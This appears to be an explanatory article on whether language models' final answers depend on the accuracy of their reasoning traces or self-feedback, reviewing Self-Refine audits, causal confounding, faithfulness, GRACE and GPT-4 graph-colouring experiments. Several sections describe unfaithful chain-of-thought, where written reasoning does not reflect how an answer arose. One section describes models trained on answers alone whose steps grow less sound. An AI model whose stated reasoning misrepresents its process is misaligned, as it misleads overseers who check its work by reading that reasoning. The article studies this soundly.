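# Whether language models' final answers depend on the accuracy of the feedback or reasoning they generate

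## What it means for an answer to depend on accurate feedback or reasoning

Large language models are programs that generate text, and they often write out their working before answering a question, such as an arithmetic problem. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this working a chain of thought: a series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final output. It is also called a reasoning trace. In other set-ups, a model drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft and then revises it. In both cases, the final answer, meaning the output that someone scores, follows text that may make true or false claims about the problem or the draft. People who check a model by reading its reasoning tend to assume that the quality of the answer depends on the accuracy of that text. Whether they are right is partly a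 question of what "depends" means.

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils remain when a shop has three boxes of 12 and sells 9 pencils. The right answer is 27. The model first writes 3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 9 = 29. The multiplication is wrong, but 38 − 9 is indeed 29. The model then writes feedback that attributes the error to the subtraction, yet its revision gives 27. Real transcripts also contain cases like this, in which a right answer follows feedback that puts the error in the wrong place.

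### How a model's own text becomes input

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The input therefore includes both the user's words and the model's own earlier words. When the model produces the "27" in the revision, its input contains the question, the draft, the feedback and any earlier part of the revision.

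Given a question q, a model first draws some working t from P(t | q) and then draws an answer a from P(a | q, t). The working can shape the answer, but it doesn't have to, because the second step also includes q and the model can get the answer from the question directly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning that comes before an answer need not have caused it.

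In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) call the two extremes *stepwise* and *skip-step* reasoning. They train small models on chains of the form a × b − c → d − c → answer, the same form as the pencil problem (3 × 12 − 9 → 36 − 9 → 27). The answer depends only on the middle expression in stepwise reasoning and only on the original expression in skip-step reasoning. If the 36 is replaced with 38, a stepwise model answers 29, while a skip-step model still answers 27. Without the replacement, both models write the same correct chain, so a reader can't tell them apart from their output.

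### The three jobs in a self-refinement loop

Self-refinement, the loop in which one model drafts, criticises and revises, combines three jobs that can succeed or fail separately. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set it out as an algorithm. The model M receives the question x and produces a draft y₀. It then receives x and y₀ together with an instruction to give feedback, and produces feedback f₀. A stopping rule determines whether the loop ends there. If it does not, the model produces a revision:

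y₁ = M(instruction to revise, x, y₀, f₀)

The loop then goes back to the feedback step, and each further round adds its draft and feedback to the input.

*Critique* means finding what is wrong with the draft. It fails in the pencil example, since 38 − 9 really is 29. *Revision* means producing a new answer, and it succeeds in the example. The *stopping decision* is the judgement of whether the current answer is right and worth keeping. It is made well if the loop rejects 29 and then keeps 27. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reviews earlier research that similarly distinguishes locating a mistake from correcting a known one, and preserving right answers from fixing wrong ones.

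One piece of text can do two of these jobs at once. In Madaan and colleagues' method, the loop stops either after a fixed number of rounds or on a signal in the feedback itself. The pencil feedback contains a true verdict (29 is wrong) and a false diagnosis (the subtraction is at fault). A scorer who marks the whole text "inaccurate" is correct about the diagnosis but overlooks the verdict, which alone may be enough to prompt a better attempt.

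Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model such a loop with four error and success rates. Two belong to the checker, which may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The other two belong to the revision step: it repairs a wrong answer with probability α and damages a right one with probability β. If the current answer is right with probability b, one more revision changes the chance of a right answer by

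(1 − b)α − bβ

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. When b is 0.6, another round raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. When b is 0.9, another round changes it by 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, so a loop with a quite capable revision step still does harm if it runs too long. The formula has no term for whether the diagnosis is true. A true diagnosis can improve the revision only by raising α or lowering β, and the size of either effect has to be measured experimentally.

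### Association, causation and training

"Does accurate text go with right answers?" is a question of association, and transcripts are enough to answer it. Let A stand for a right final answer and F for accurate text. The observed gap is

P(A | F) − P(A | not F)

that is, the share of right answers among cases with accurate text, minus the share among cases with inaccurate text. The pencil case counts as a right answer in the "not F" group.

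"Would making the text wrong change the answer?" is a question of causation. To answer it an experimenter has to set F instead of waiting to see what the model writes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the causal gap is

P(A | do(F)) − P(A | do(not F))

where do(F) means that someone has put accurate text in place, whatever the model would have written. For the pencils, the experimenter keeps the question and the draft, swaps the feedback for a true remark that 3 × 12 is 36, and runs the revision again. If the revision gives 27 with either text, the accuracy of the feedback made no difference in that case.

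"Does learning from accurate text make a better model?" is a question about training. To answer it, an experimenter trains one copy of a model on worked solutions with correct steps and another on solutions with errors in the steps, then compares their answers to new questions. This is also a causal comparison, but the text acts by changing the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is no longer in the input during the test. The toy task of Wang and colleagues allows both kinds of intervention. With a chosen probability, they replace the middle number in each training example but keep the final answer, so an example might read 3 × 12 − 9 → 38 − 9 → 27. After training, they replace the middle number in chains the model has written and check whether the answer changes. A model could learn multiplication from accurate worked solutions and still give answers that do not vary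 with its own working, so evidence about training does not settle the causal question of whether answers depend on that working, and vice versa.

### How difficulty can create a gap without a cause

An observed gap can differ from the causal one, though people often treat them as the same. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates the difference with an imaginary family of 20. Seven of the 13 members who receive a heart transplant die, compared with three of the seven who don't. Yet 10 of the 20 would have died if everyone had received a transplant, and the same number if no one had. This mismatch would be expected if sicker members were more likely to get a transplant.

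A hard question makes a language model more likely to generate inaccurate feedback or reasoning and more likely to answer wrongly, whether or not that text influences the answer. Difficulty is therefore a confounder, meaning a common cause of both. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) use a causal model in which difficulty affects the correctness of the reasoning trace and, by a separate path, the correctness of the answer.

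Suppose a model revises its answers to 200 questions, half of them easy and half hard. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | After accurate feedback | After inaccurate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 72 right of 80 (90%) | 18 right of 20 (90%) |
| 100 hard questions | 6 right of 20 (30%) | 24 right of 80 (30%) |
| All 200 questions | 78 right of 100 (78%) | 42 right of 100 (42%) |

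The bottom row shows an observed gap of 36 percentage points. Within each level of difficulty, though, the model does equally well after accurate and inaccurate feedback. The whole gap arises because most of the accurate feedback concerns easy questions. Weighting the rate at each level by that level's share of all questions gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% with accurate feedback and the same 60% with inaccurate feedback, so the estimated causal gap is zero. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) gives this adjustment for estimating the effect of using a mathematical concept, where hard problems lower both the use of the concept and the chance of a right answer.

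The adjustment works here because the example assumes that difficulty is the only common cause and can be measured exactly. Neither assumption is safe for real transcripts. Pan and Pan use the number of operations in an arithmetic problem as a stand-in for difficulty, but two problems with the same number of operations can still differ a good deal in difficulty. An experiment avoids both assumptions by assigning accurate or inaccurate feedback at random, so that hard questions are equally likely to receive either. With a language model, an experimenter can do better than random assignment by running the same model on the same question and draft with both versions of the feedback, and repeating each run to average out the randomness in sampling. This isn't possible in the transplant example, because each patient either has the transplant or does not.

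The table also contains two percentages that are easy to confuse, neither of which is a causal effect. After inaccurate feedback, 42% of answers are right, but 35% of right answers (42 of 120) followed inaccurate feedback. For reasoning, Wang and colleagues define separate measures of how often wrong reasoning leads to a right solution and how often a right solution has wrong reasoning behind it.

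### What a causal gap leaves open

Even in a well-run experiment, P(A | do(not F)) has no single value until the experimenter specifies which errors to insert, because text can be wrong in many ways. *Causal Inference* similarly warns that "the effect of a heart transplant" is not well defined if surgeons differ in skill and the choice of surgeon affects the outcome. Feedback could falsely state that the pencil draft goes wrong in the subtraction, or that 3 × 12 is 34. A model that recomputes everything from the question will answer 27 in both cases. A model that copies numbers from its feedback will answer 25 after the second remark but may still answer 27 after the first.

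Individual effects can also cancel out, so a causal gap of zero means that accuracy makes no difference on average, not that it never matters. In the textbook's family, the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of the 20 members, but it harms six and helps six, so the average effect is zero. Accurate feedback might likewise correct some answers and make others wrong, for example by prompting a rewrite in which the model fixes the multiplication but then makes a mistake in the subtraction.

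The results also depend on the choice of questions. If a model can solve the pencil problem without any working, wrong working may do little harm to its accuracy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) calls this the question-solvability confound and gives a test for it, which is to compare the model's accuracy with the trace to its accuracy with the question alone. If the trace adds almost nothing, an answer that stays correct despite errors in the trace is little evidence about questions the model can't solve without one.

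### Accuracy and faithfulness

So far, "accurate" has meant that a text correctly describes the problem or draft it is about. A trace that gives 3 × 12 as 38 is inaccurate in this sense, because the product is 36. Faithfulness is a different property. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. That process can contain mistakes, so a faithful trace can still be inaccurate about the problem. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

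All four combinations are possible. The right-hand column below is true by stipulation, since the written trace alone would not reveal it.

| | Trace and final answer | How the answer came about |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and faithful | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 9 = 27. Answer: 27 | The model computed 36 and subtracted 9 from it |
| Accurate, not faithful | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 9 = 27. Answer: 27 | The model reproduced 27 from a copy of the problem in its training data |
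| Inaccurate but faithful | 3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 9 = 29. Answer: 29 | The model computed 38 and subtracted 9 from it |
| Neither | 3 × 12 = 38, so 27 remain. Answer: 27 | The model computed 27 from the question and made no use of the 38 |

The trace in the bottom row shows silent recovery, where a right answer follows an error without any mention of the error in the text. The third row may be the most useful to someone looking for faults, because it shows exactly where the model went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct-answer labels to judge faithfulness, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be as faithful as an explanation of a right one. They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, so the all-or-nothing table is a simplification.

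Papers define "faithful" differently. Under one of Wang and colleagues' definitions, a chain is faithful only if its reasoning step and its solution are both correct, which would make the third row unfaithful. Their stricter definition, based on intervention, requires stepwise reasoning and still requires correct steps. A percentage of "unfaithful" traces may therefore partly measure how often the model makes mistakes.

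Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One proxy is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. This provides evidence but not proof, because an answer can depend on a trace for reasons other than the trace's stated meaning. Lanham and colleagues consider two such reasons: the model may benefit from extra computation while it writes, or its choice of words may carry hidden information.

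The intervention can still distinguish between different explanations of the same trace. Suppose a trace reads 3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 9 = 27. The model may have worked out 27 directly from the question without using the 38, or it may have subtracted incorrectly from 38, so that the two errors cancelled. If an experimenter changes the 38 to 48 and the model still answers 27, it probably didn't use the number in the trace. An answer near 39 would suggest that it did, and that the original errors cancelled.

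## How often right answers follow flawed feedback or flawed reasoning

The most direct way to find out how often right answers follow flawed text is to read transcripts. For each case, an auditor marks the errors in what the model wrote before its final answer, then checks whether that answer is right. This measures only an association, and the result depends heavily on which cases the auditor picks and what counts as an error.

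Madaan and colleagues did an early audit of feedback in 2023, when they ran their Self-Refine loop on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures don't show how well current systems criticise their own work.

### An audit of 70 revisions

Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases in which the loop had improved the draft and 35 in which it had not. The cases came from two tasks, making Python programs run faster and solving grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In 61% of the successes, accurate and useful feedback had led to a precise fix. In another 33%, the revision fixed the problem even though the feedback was partially incorrect. They attributed 33% of the failures to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, and only 6% to a revision that mishandled good feedback.

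Neither 61% nor 33% matches a whole number of cases out of 35, so the counts behind these figures are approximate. The nearest counts are 21 successes after accurate feedback and 12 after flawed feedback, which leaves two successes that fit neither description. Among the failures, 94% is 33 cases with flawed feedback, which leaves two with good feedback.

| | Revision succeeded | Revision failed | Success rate |
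|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate feedback | 21 | 2 | 21/23 = 91% |
| Flawed feedback | 12 | 33 | 12/45 = 27% |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. They are 21/2 = 10.5 after accurate feedback and 12/33 = 0.36 after flawed feedback, so the odds ratio is about 29.

The success rates in the last column are not estimates of how often the loop succeeds in ordinary use. By choosing equal numbers of successes and failures, Madaan and colleagues fixed the overall success rate of the sample at one half. Suppose that failures were really nine times as common as successes. Each audited failure would then stand for nine times as many real cases as each audited success, and the table would become:

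| | Revision succeeded | Revision failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate feedback | 21 | 18 | 21/39 = 54% |
| Flawed feedback | 12 | 297 | 12/309 = 4% |

Both rates fall sharply, but the odds ratio is still (21/18) ÷ (12/297), or about 29. This holds in general. Let a and b be the true numbers of successes after accurate and flawed feedback, and c and d the corresponding numbers of failures. If the auditor keeps a fraction s of the successes and a fraction f of the failures, the odds ratio in the sample is

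(sa / fc) ÷ (sb / fd) = ad / bc

and both fractions cancel. They cancel only if the auditor's choice within each outcome has nothing to do with the quality of the feedback. Someone who preferred clear or striking transcripts would bias the odds ratio too.

The odds ratio of 29 compares odds rather than probabilities. Success is 3.4 times as likely after accurate feedback as after flawed feedback in the audited sample, and about 14 times as likely in the nine-to-one version. The odds ratio is also very imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 6 to about 140, and the approximation is itself unreliable when one cell of the table holds two cases. If a second reader had found that four failures followed accurate feedback, instead of two, the odds ratio would drop below 14.

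A more serious problem is that Madaan and colleagues categorized successes and failures differently. They described the feedback that came before successes, but for failures they assigned blame, and a revision can go wrong for its own reasons even when the feedback also contains a mistake. The "partially incorrect" feedback before successes may also have contained less serious mistakes than the flawed feedback before failures. If the readers knew the outcome when they judged the feedback, hindsight could have widened the gap further. The percentages also combine programming with mathematics, so a difference between the tasks could produce part of the association, as difficulty did in the invented example of 200 questions.

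Even so, only extensive misclassification would remove the association. For the odds ratio to be 1, about 22 of the 35 failures would need to have followed accurate feedback. The audit is decent evidence that accurate feedback was associated with successful revision in these cases, but it gives only weak evidence of how strong the association was.

Madaan and colleagues also audited replies in conversations, where the loop rates a draft on qualities such as how informative it is. They classed the feedback as incorrect in 25% of cases, too generic in 30% and wrongly scored in 10%. They judged the revision robust to bad feedback in 60% of cases, but in 25% it ignored good feedback. A revision step that makes little use of its feedback would produce both results, so robustness here may not mean that the model recognised the bad feedback. The revision categories add up to 115%, so some cases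 fall under more than one, and readers cannot rebuild a two-by-two table from them.

### Improvement with vague feedback or none

In a separate experiment, Madaan and colleagues had the model revise with specific feedback, generic feedback or no feedback. Specific feedback on a program might be to avoid repeated calculations in a loop, while generic feedback would be "Improve the efficiency of the code".

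| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The code score is the percentage of programs that the model sped up. The other two scores depend on how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the output.

Specific feedback scores higher than generic feedback on every task, but the margins vary widely. On code, ChatGPT scored 23.9 without revision. Generic feedback added 2.1 points and specific feedback added 3.6. The confidence intervals extend about 3.5 points either side of each score, and Madaan and colleagues do not mark even the 3.6-point gain as statistically significant. Feedback made a larger difference in another of their code comparisons, where the model optimised 9.7% of programs directly, 10.4% after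 two rounds of revision without feedback, and 15.6% after two rounds with it. On the sentiment task, removing the feedback ruined the result.

They also tried replacing the feedback on sentiment with the words "something is wrong". This is close to binary feedback, which marks an answer wrong without explaining why. The refined reviews kept much of the benefit on sentiment, winning 73% of comparisons, down from 85% with full feedback. They kept less of it on how dramatic they were, winning 59%, down from 80%.

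These comparisons test how much detail in the feedback helps, not whether its accuracy matters. No condition contains deliberately false feedback, and "Improve the efficiency of the code" is vague but good advice for any slow program.

The loop barely improved scores in mathematics. GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of the GSM8K problems with or without it, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. On a test of 1,319 problems, 0.2 percentage points is about three problems. Madaan and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to poor critiques, since in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. About a quarter of its drafts were wrong, so at least three-quarters of the wrong drafts must have received that feedback.

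When Madaan and colleagues used the correct answers to limit revision to wrong drafts, the scores rose to 68.9% for GPT-3.5, 76.2% for ChatGPT and 93.8% for GPT-4. Right drafts were left alone, so the whole gain came from fixing about 13% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, 6% of ChatGPT's and 13% of GPT-4's. According to one of their appendices, the mathematics loop in general used correct labels to decide when to continue, so there is some doubt about how the ordinary runs worked. Being told reliably which drafts were wrong was enough to make the loop useful, even though the model still had to work out what had gone wrong.

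Further attempts at a problem can raise a score even if the feedback doesn't help. To check for this, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four independent outputs and asked people to compare the refined output with all of them. People still preferred the refined output, which is evidence against repeated sampling as the whole explanation on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. This doesn't show that the feedback was accurate, because a model can improve a text by revising it, whatever feedback it wrote.

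### A replication and its objection

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reran the loop on five of the seven Self-Refine tasks and questioned what the scores measure. One of the tasks is to write a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given words. Madaan and colleagues had reported that the average score on this task rose from 29.0 to 49.7 over three rounds, among their largest gains. In the replication, the revisions often ignored the feedback and just extended the previous sentence, yet the score kept rising. When the models revised reviews for sentiment, they made them more and more positive, and when they revised code for readability, they made the variable names longer and more descriptive.

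Jiang and colleagues also asked the models to choose between their earlier and revised outputs, where random choice would favor the revised version 50% of the time. The models chose the revised version in 58.7% of cases for sentiment and 46.5% for acronyms, with the other three tasks in between.

This weakens the case that a higher score means the feedback was useful. It is less clear whether it shows that the revisions were no better, because people had also judged some of the original outputs. In blind comparisons of dialogue replies run by Madaan and colleagues, people preferred GPT-4's refined reply 54% of the time and its first reply 16%. In the replication, the models themselves were the judges, and the main experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives a reason to distrust them.

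In that experiment, a model wrote several answers to each question and then picked the best one. The researchers compared the score of its picks with the score of answers chosen at random. If models judged their own work well, their picks would score clearly higher. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, they did not score significantly higher. On GSM8K, picking raised GPT-4-turbo's score from 93.6% to 94.3% but lowered that of one of the smaller LLaMA-2 chat models from 28.3% to 22.8%. Small real gains are still possible, and the strongest models' picks did score slightly higher on nearly every task. But a model that can barely pick out its better answers will also struggle to tell whether a revision improved on a draft, so a preference near 50% could be due to poor judging as easily as poor revising.

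Jiang and colleagues did not rerun mathematics, where the original gains were negligible, or code optimisation, which they considered too complex to run. The audit of 70 revisions covered only those two tasks, so the objection does not affect its findings.

### Right answers after flawed reasoning

For reasoning traces, the best-known early figure is much lower. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model, reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem. They count one trace with incorrect reasoning in an appendix but two in the main text, so the rate is 2% or 4%. One case in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%.

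Their example of a lucky answer is a problem about 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow. A third go for a swim, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. The model wrote that 12 penguins swim and 12 go into the cave, then answered 12. The answer is right, because 36 − 12 − 12 is 12, but the model never wrote the subtraction and may have copied the last number it had produced. An auditor who looked only for false statements would pass the trace, because every sentence in it is true.

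Wei and colleagues also describe five traces with "minor imperfections" that they counted as correct. One contains the equation 60 − 1/3 = 40, where the model meant to remove a third of 60 workers. In another, lunch guests eat 14 pieces of pie and leave 26, but in the problem they eat 26 and leave 14. A third gives two different wrong totals for the number of windows in each of two houses, but still reaches the right total for both houses. A fourth has 20 × 10 = 2 dollars, which is true only if the 20 is in cents. An auditor who agreed with them about what the traces contain, but counted every false statement or missing step as a flaw, could reasonably find five flawed traces among these 50 right answers, or 10%.

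The missing subtraction in the penguin trace is a gap, not a false statement, so it is not a case of silent recovery, in which a model corrects an error without saying so. Silent recovery is harder to establish. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it and found little beyond cases probably explained by contamination, where the test problem was in the model's training data and the model could have recalled the answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

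*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a recent benchmark, gives a far higher figure. Among reasoning traces with at least one flawed step, 49.5% still end in the right answer. Pham and colleagues gave ten models questions with accompanying passages and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two of the four question sources require linking facts across Wikipedia passages, and the other two contain logic questions from standardised exams. Annotators labelled each of the 2,044 steps in a test set of 437 traces. The paper calls a flawed step "unfaithful", meaning that the passages don't support it, either directly or by valid deduction. It explicitly distinguishes this from whether the reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer.

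The 49.5% is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often traces without a flawed step end in a right answer. The overall scores give a rough idea. They were 60% to 62% on the Wikipedia questions and 69% to 71% on the exam questions, under a measure that can give partial credit. If about two-thirds of all answers are right, but only half of those after flawed steps are, then answers after clean traces must be right more than two-thirds of the time. Flawed steps are therefore associated with wrong answers here too, though probably less strongly than in the audit of Self-Refine.

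Training can make a model's final answers more accurate without making the steps before them sounder. Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model by rewarding it only for its final answers. Its score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its score for supported steps, as rated by another language model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. A model with 8 billion parameters showed a weaker form of the same pattern, while one with 4 billion improved slightly on both scores. When they added a reward for supported steps, both answers and steps improved at all three sizes.

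### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between 2% and 49.5% arises because Wei and colleagues measured the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning, while Pham and colleagues measured the share of flawed traces that ended in right answers. The second share can be estimated for Wei and colleagues' audit too. LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the GSM8K problems, so out of 1,000 it would answer 143 correctly, about three of them through incorrect reasoning. It would answer the other 857 wrongly, and Wei and colleagues found some error in all 50 of the wrong traces they read. About three in 860 flawed traces, or 0.3%, would then end in a right answer.

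| | Share of right answers with flawed text before them | Share of cases with flawed text that end right |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, feedback | 33% of successful revisions | 27% in a sample balanced by outcome |
| Wei and colleagues, reasoning | 2% or 4% | About 0.3% (estimated, using the 2%) |
| Pham and colleagues, reasoning | Not reported | 49.5% |

Comparing the figures on the same basis makes the gap larger. Part of that gap exists because LaMDA was a weak solver, and a model that seldom gets a problem right will seldom get it right after a flawed trace.

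Answer format also matters. Wei and colleagues warn that their low rate probably reflects how hard it is to hit the right number by coincidence, and that lucky answers are much more likely when a question is multiple-choice or has only two possible answers. A random guess is right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two. But multiple-choice guessing cannot fully explain the results for GRACE, where the share of flawed traces that end in a right answer is 47.3% for the exam questions, which are multiple-choice, and 51.6% for the Wikipedia questions, which are not. Answers to the Wikipedia questions are mostly names or short facts that appear in the passages, and some questions ask the model to compare two entities, so there may be few plausible answers there too.

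GRACE also counts a step as flawed if the model brings in outside knowledge, even if that knowledge is correct. Suppose a passage names a film's director but not the director's birthplace, and the model correctly recalls the birthplace from memory before reaching the right answer. A GRACE annotator would mark that step as flawed even though it is factually accurate. Claims the passages don't support, which include both invented facts and outside knowledge, make up 46.2% of the flawed steps in the Wikipedia questions. It is unknown how many of these claims were true, but the more that were, the less relevant the 49.5% is to whether false reasoning leads to right answers.

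Pham and colleagues also chose difficult traces for the test set. Three language models labelled a pool of 160,000 traces, and the test set came from those on which they disagreed. This suits a benchmark for error detection, but it means that the 49.5% is not the rate in ordinary use. Blatant errors are probably under-represented, because the three models would have agreed on them, and such errors may well be the ones that most often lead to wrong answers.

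Finally, the studies differ in who judged the feedback or reasoning. Madaan and colleagues judged it themselves, as did Wei and colleagues. In GRACE, two trained annotators labelled each trace independently, and another person settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement on whether a step was flawed was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models were less reliable at detecting flawed steps. The best scored 81 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 46. An audit that relied on such a model would miss some flawed steps and flag some sound ones.

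Some automatic judges are unsuitable in principle for finding errors in reasoning that reaches the right answer. One common kind learns to predict from a partial trace whether the final answer will be right, and treats a fall in that prediction as the sign of a bad step. If a model writes something false but is still on course for the right answer, the prediction need not fall. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, tested such a judge on simple arithmetic. They gave Llama-3-8B two whole numbers, x and y, each below 100,000, and asked it for 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The model got the first step right 80% of the time, the second 98% and the third 42%. The judge's average prediction was 0.24 after every step, apparently because it depended on the size of x and y and not on the working.

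Step-by-step accuracy does not show how often the model recovers from a mistake. In this test, the model made a mistake in 3x or 2y in 20% to 22% of cases. The three percentages would be the same whether all the right totals followed correct steps or as many as half of them followed a mistake. Measuring recovery requires checking the steps and the total of each case together.

Ton and colleagues propose a measure that does not need anyone to label the steps. They train a second model to predict the correct answer Y from the trace so far, and define the information gain of step j as

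log p(Y | trace up to step j) − log p(Y | trace up to step j − 1)

A positive value means that the step made the correct answer easier to predict. They tried this on solutions to harder mathematics problems in which people had marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, −0.011 for neutral ones and 0.058 for incorrect ones. Ton and colleagues stress that incorrect steps have a lower gain than correct ones, but the positive average also means that incorrect steps still tended to make the right answer slightly easier to predict. This average depends on how well the second model predicts and may hide a mixture of useful and useless steps, but it is a reason not to assume that a step marked as wrong contains no information about the answer.

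## Experiments that change or remove the feedback

We can't tell from transcripts alone whether accurate feedback causes right answers, so some researchers control the feedback themselves. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) did this in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, using a puzzle whose answers a short program can check.

### Colouring graphs with GPT-4

A graph is a set of points (vertices), some joined by lines (edges). The puzzle is to colour the vertices using only a few colours, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can take a lot of trial and error, but checking one only means looking at each edge once.

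Stechly and colleagues generated 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 vertices and an average of 24 edges, and described each one in sentences such as "Vertex 0 is connected to vertex 7." GPT-4 proposed a colouring, and the loop stopped if a checker accepted it. Otherwise the checker's feedback was added to the conversation, along with all the earlier attempts, and GPT-4 tried again. After 15 rounds of feedback, the latest answer became final.

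In one version, the checker was GPT-4 with a separate prompt. In the others, it was a sound verifier, a program that accepts every correct colouring and rejects every incorrect one. Depending on the version, the verifier reported only that the colouring was wrong (binary feedback), identified the first wrong edge, or listed all the wrong edges.

| Who decided when to stop | Feedback | Graphs solved |
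|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one attempt) | None | 16% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's own critique | 1% |
| Sound verifier | Binary, first error or all errors | Nearly 40% in each case |
| Sound verifier | GPT-4's own critique | 40% |
| Sound verifier | None (15 independent attempts) | 40% |

The drop from 16% to 1% came from bad stopping decisions. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 loops. In 39 of them, it rejected the colouring, citing pairs of vertices that supposedly shared both an edge and a colour. In the other loop, the correct colouring came after the last round of feedback, so it became the final answer. GPT-4 accepted a colouring in four loops, and all four colourings were wrong.

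The 40% for GPT-4's critique with a sound verifier comes from rescoring the same transcripts. Stechly and colleagues counted a graph as solved if any attempt was correct, because a loop runs the same way until the first correct colouring, whether GPT-4 or a sound verifier decides whether to accept each colouring. This slightly favours the other conditions, since GPT-4 stopped four loops too early, and a sound verifier would have let them continue.

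An experiment by Stechly and colleagues comes close to directly estimating how much the accuracy of feedback affects GPT-4's final answers. GPT-4's critiques were mostly false. When it checked 500 graph colourings separately, it rejected a colouring for a reason that matched the graph only about a quarter of the time. Yet it solved about as many graphs after its own critiques as after a complete and true list of errors. The experiment varied the diagnosis of what was wrong with a colouring. The verdict that the colouring was wrong was true in every condition, because a sound verifier would have ended the loop if the colouring had been right.

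With only 100 graphs, the 95% interval around a score of 40% runs from about 30% to 50%. Using the same graphs in every condition makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a gain of five or even ten percentage points from true diagnoses could still have gone undetected.

### Feedback that was false by design

Stechly and colleagues also tested deliberately false feedback. They picked an edge that GPT-4 had coloured correctly and told it the edge was wrong. They counted GPT-4 as following the feedback if its next answer changed the edge so that the two vertices had different colours.

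| Feedback | Messages | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| First real error | 1,066 | 94% |
| All real errors, at least one fixed | 1,102 | 98% |
| All real errors, average share fixed | 1,102 | 84% |
| A false error | 1,083 | 94% |

Their conclusion is that GPT-4 made local changes on request, without distinguishing real errors from invented ones or considering the colouring as a whole.

Following true feedback may not solve the puzzle either. Suppose vertices A and B are both red and share an edge, and A also has a green neighbour and a blue one. Recolouring A green or blue fixes the conflict with B but creates one with the neighbour of that colour. The solution may require changing several vertices not listed in the feedback.

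The number of messages gives a rough idea of how well GPT-4 did with false feedback. It solved 16 graphs at the first attempt, so the other 84 could have received at most 84 × 15 = 1,260 messages. They received 1,083, which is 177 fewer. A graph solved later received at least one message, so it accounts for at most 14 of that difference. GPT-4 must therefore have solved at least 13 more graphs, or 29 in total. This assumes that the first attempts were the same and that a sound verifier stopped the loop. The message count also falls between those for the two kinds of true feedback, so the success rate was probably similar.

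The 94% figure is weaker evidence of obedience than it seems. In a sample of 100 of GPT-4's own colourings, 240 of roughly 2,400 edges were wrong, so about 90% of edges in a typical GPT-4 colouring have differently coloured ends regardless of the feedback. An edge that is the subject of a false complaint already has differently coloured ends, and would keep them if GPT-4 ignored the complaint. The 94% is therefore evidence of obedience only if the count required at least one of the two vertices to change colour. The stated definition suggests that it did, but a fair test would also measure how often GPT-4 recolours an end of an edge that the feedback doesn't mention.

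### How much repeated sampling can explain

A loop with 15 rounds of feedback gives the model up to 16 attempts. To measure the effect of extra attempts without feedback, Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 15 independent answers to the original question and counted the graph as solved if any answer was right. This method, called repeated sampling, solved 40% of the graphs with 15 samples and slightly fewer with five. Madaan and colleagues' earlier comparison with four samples used people's preferences instead of a verifier.

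The benefit of extra attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent and each has the same probability p of being right. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

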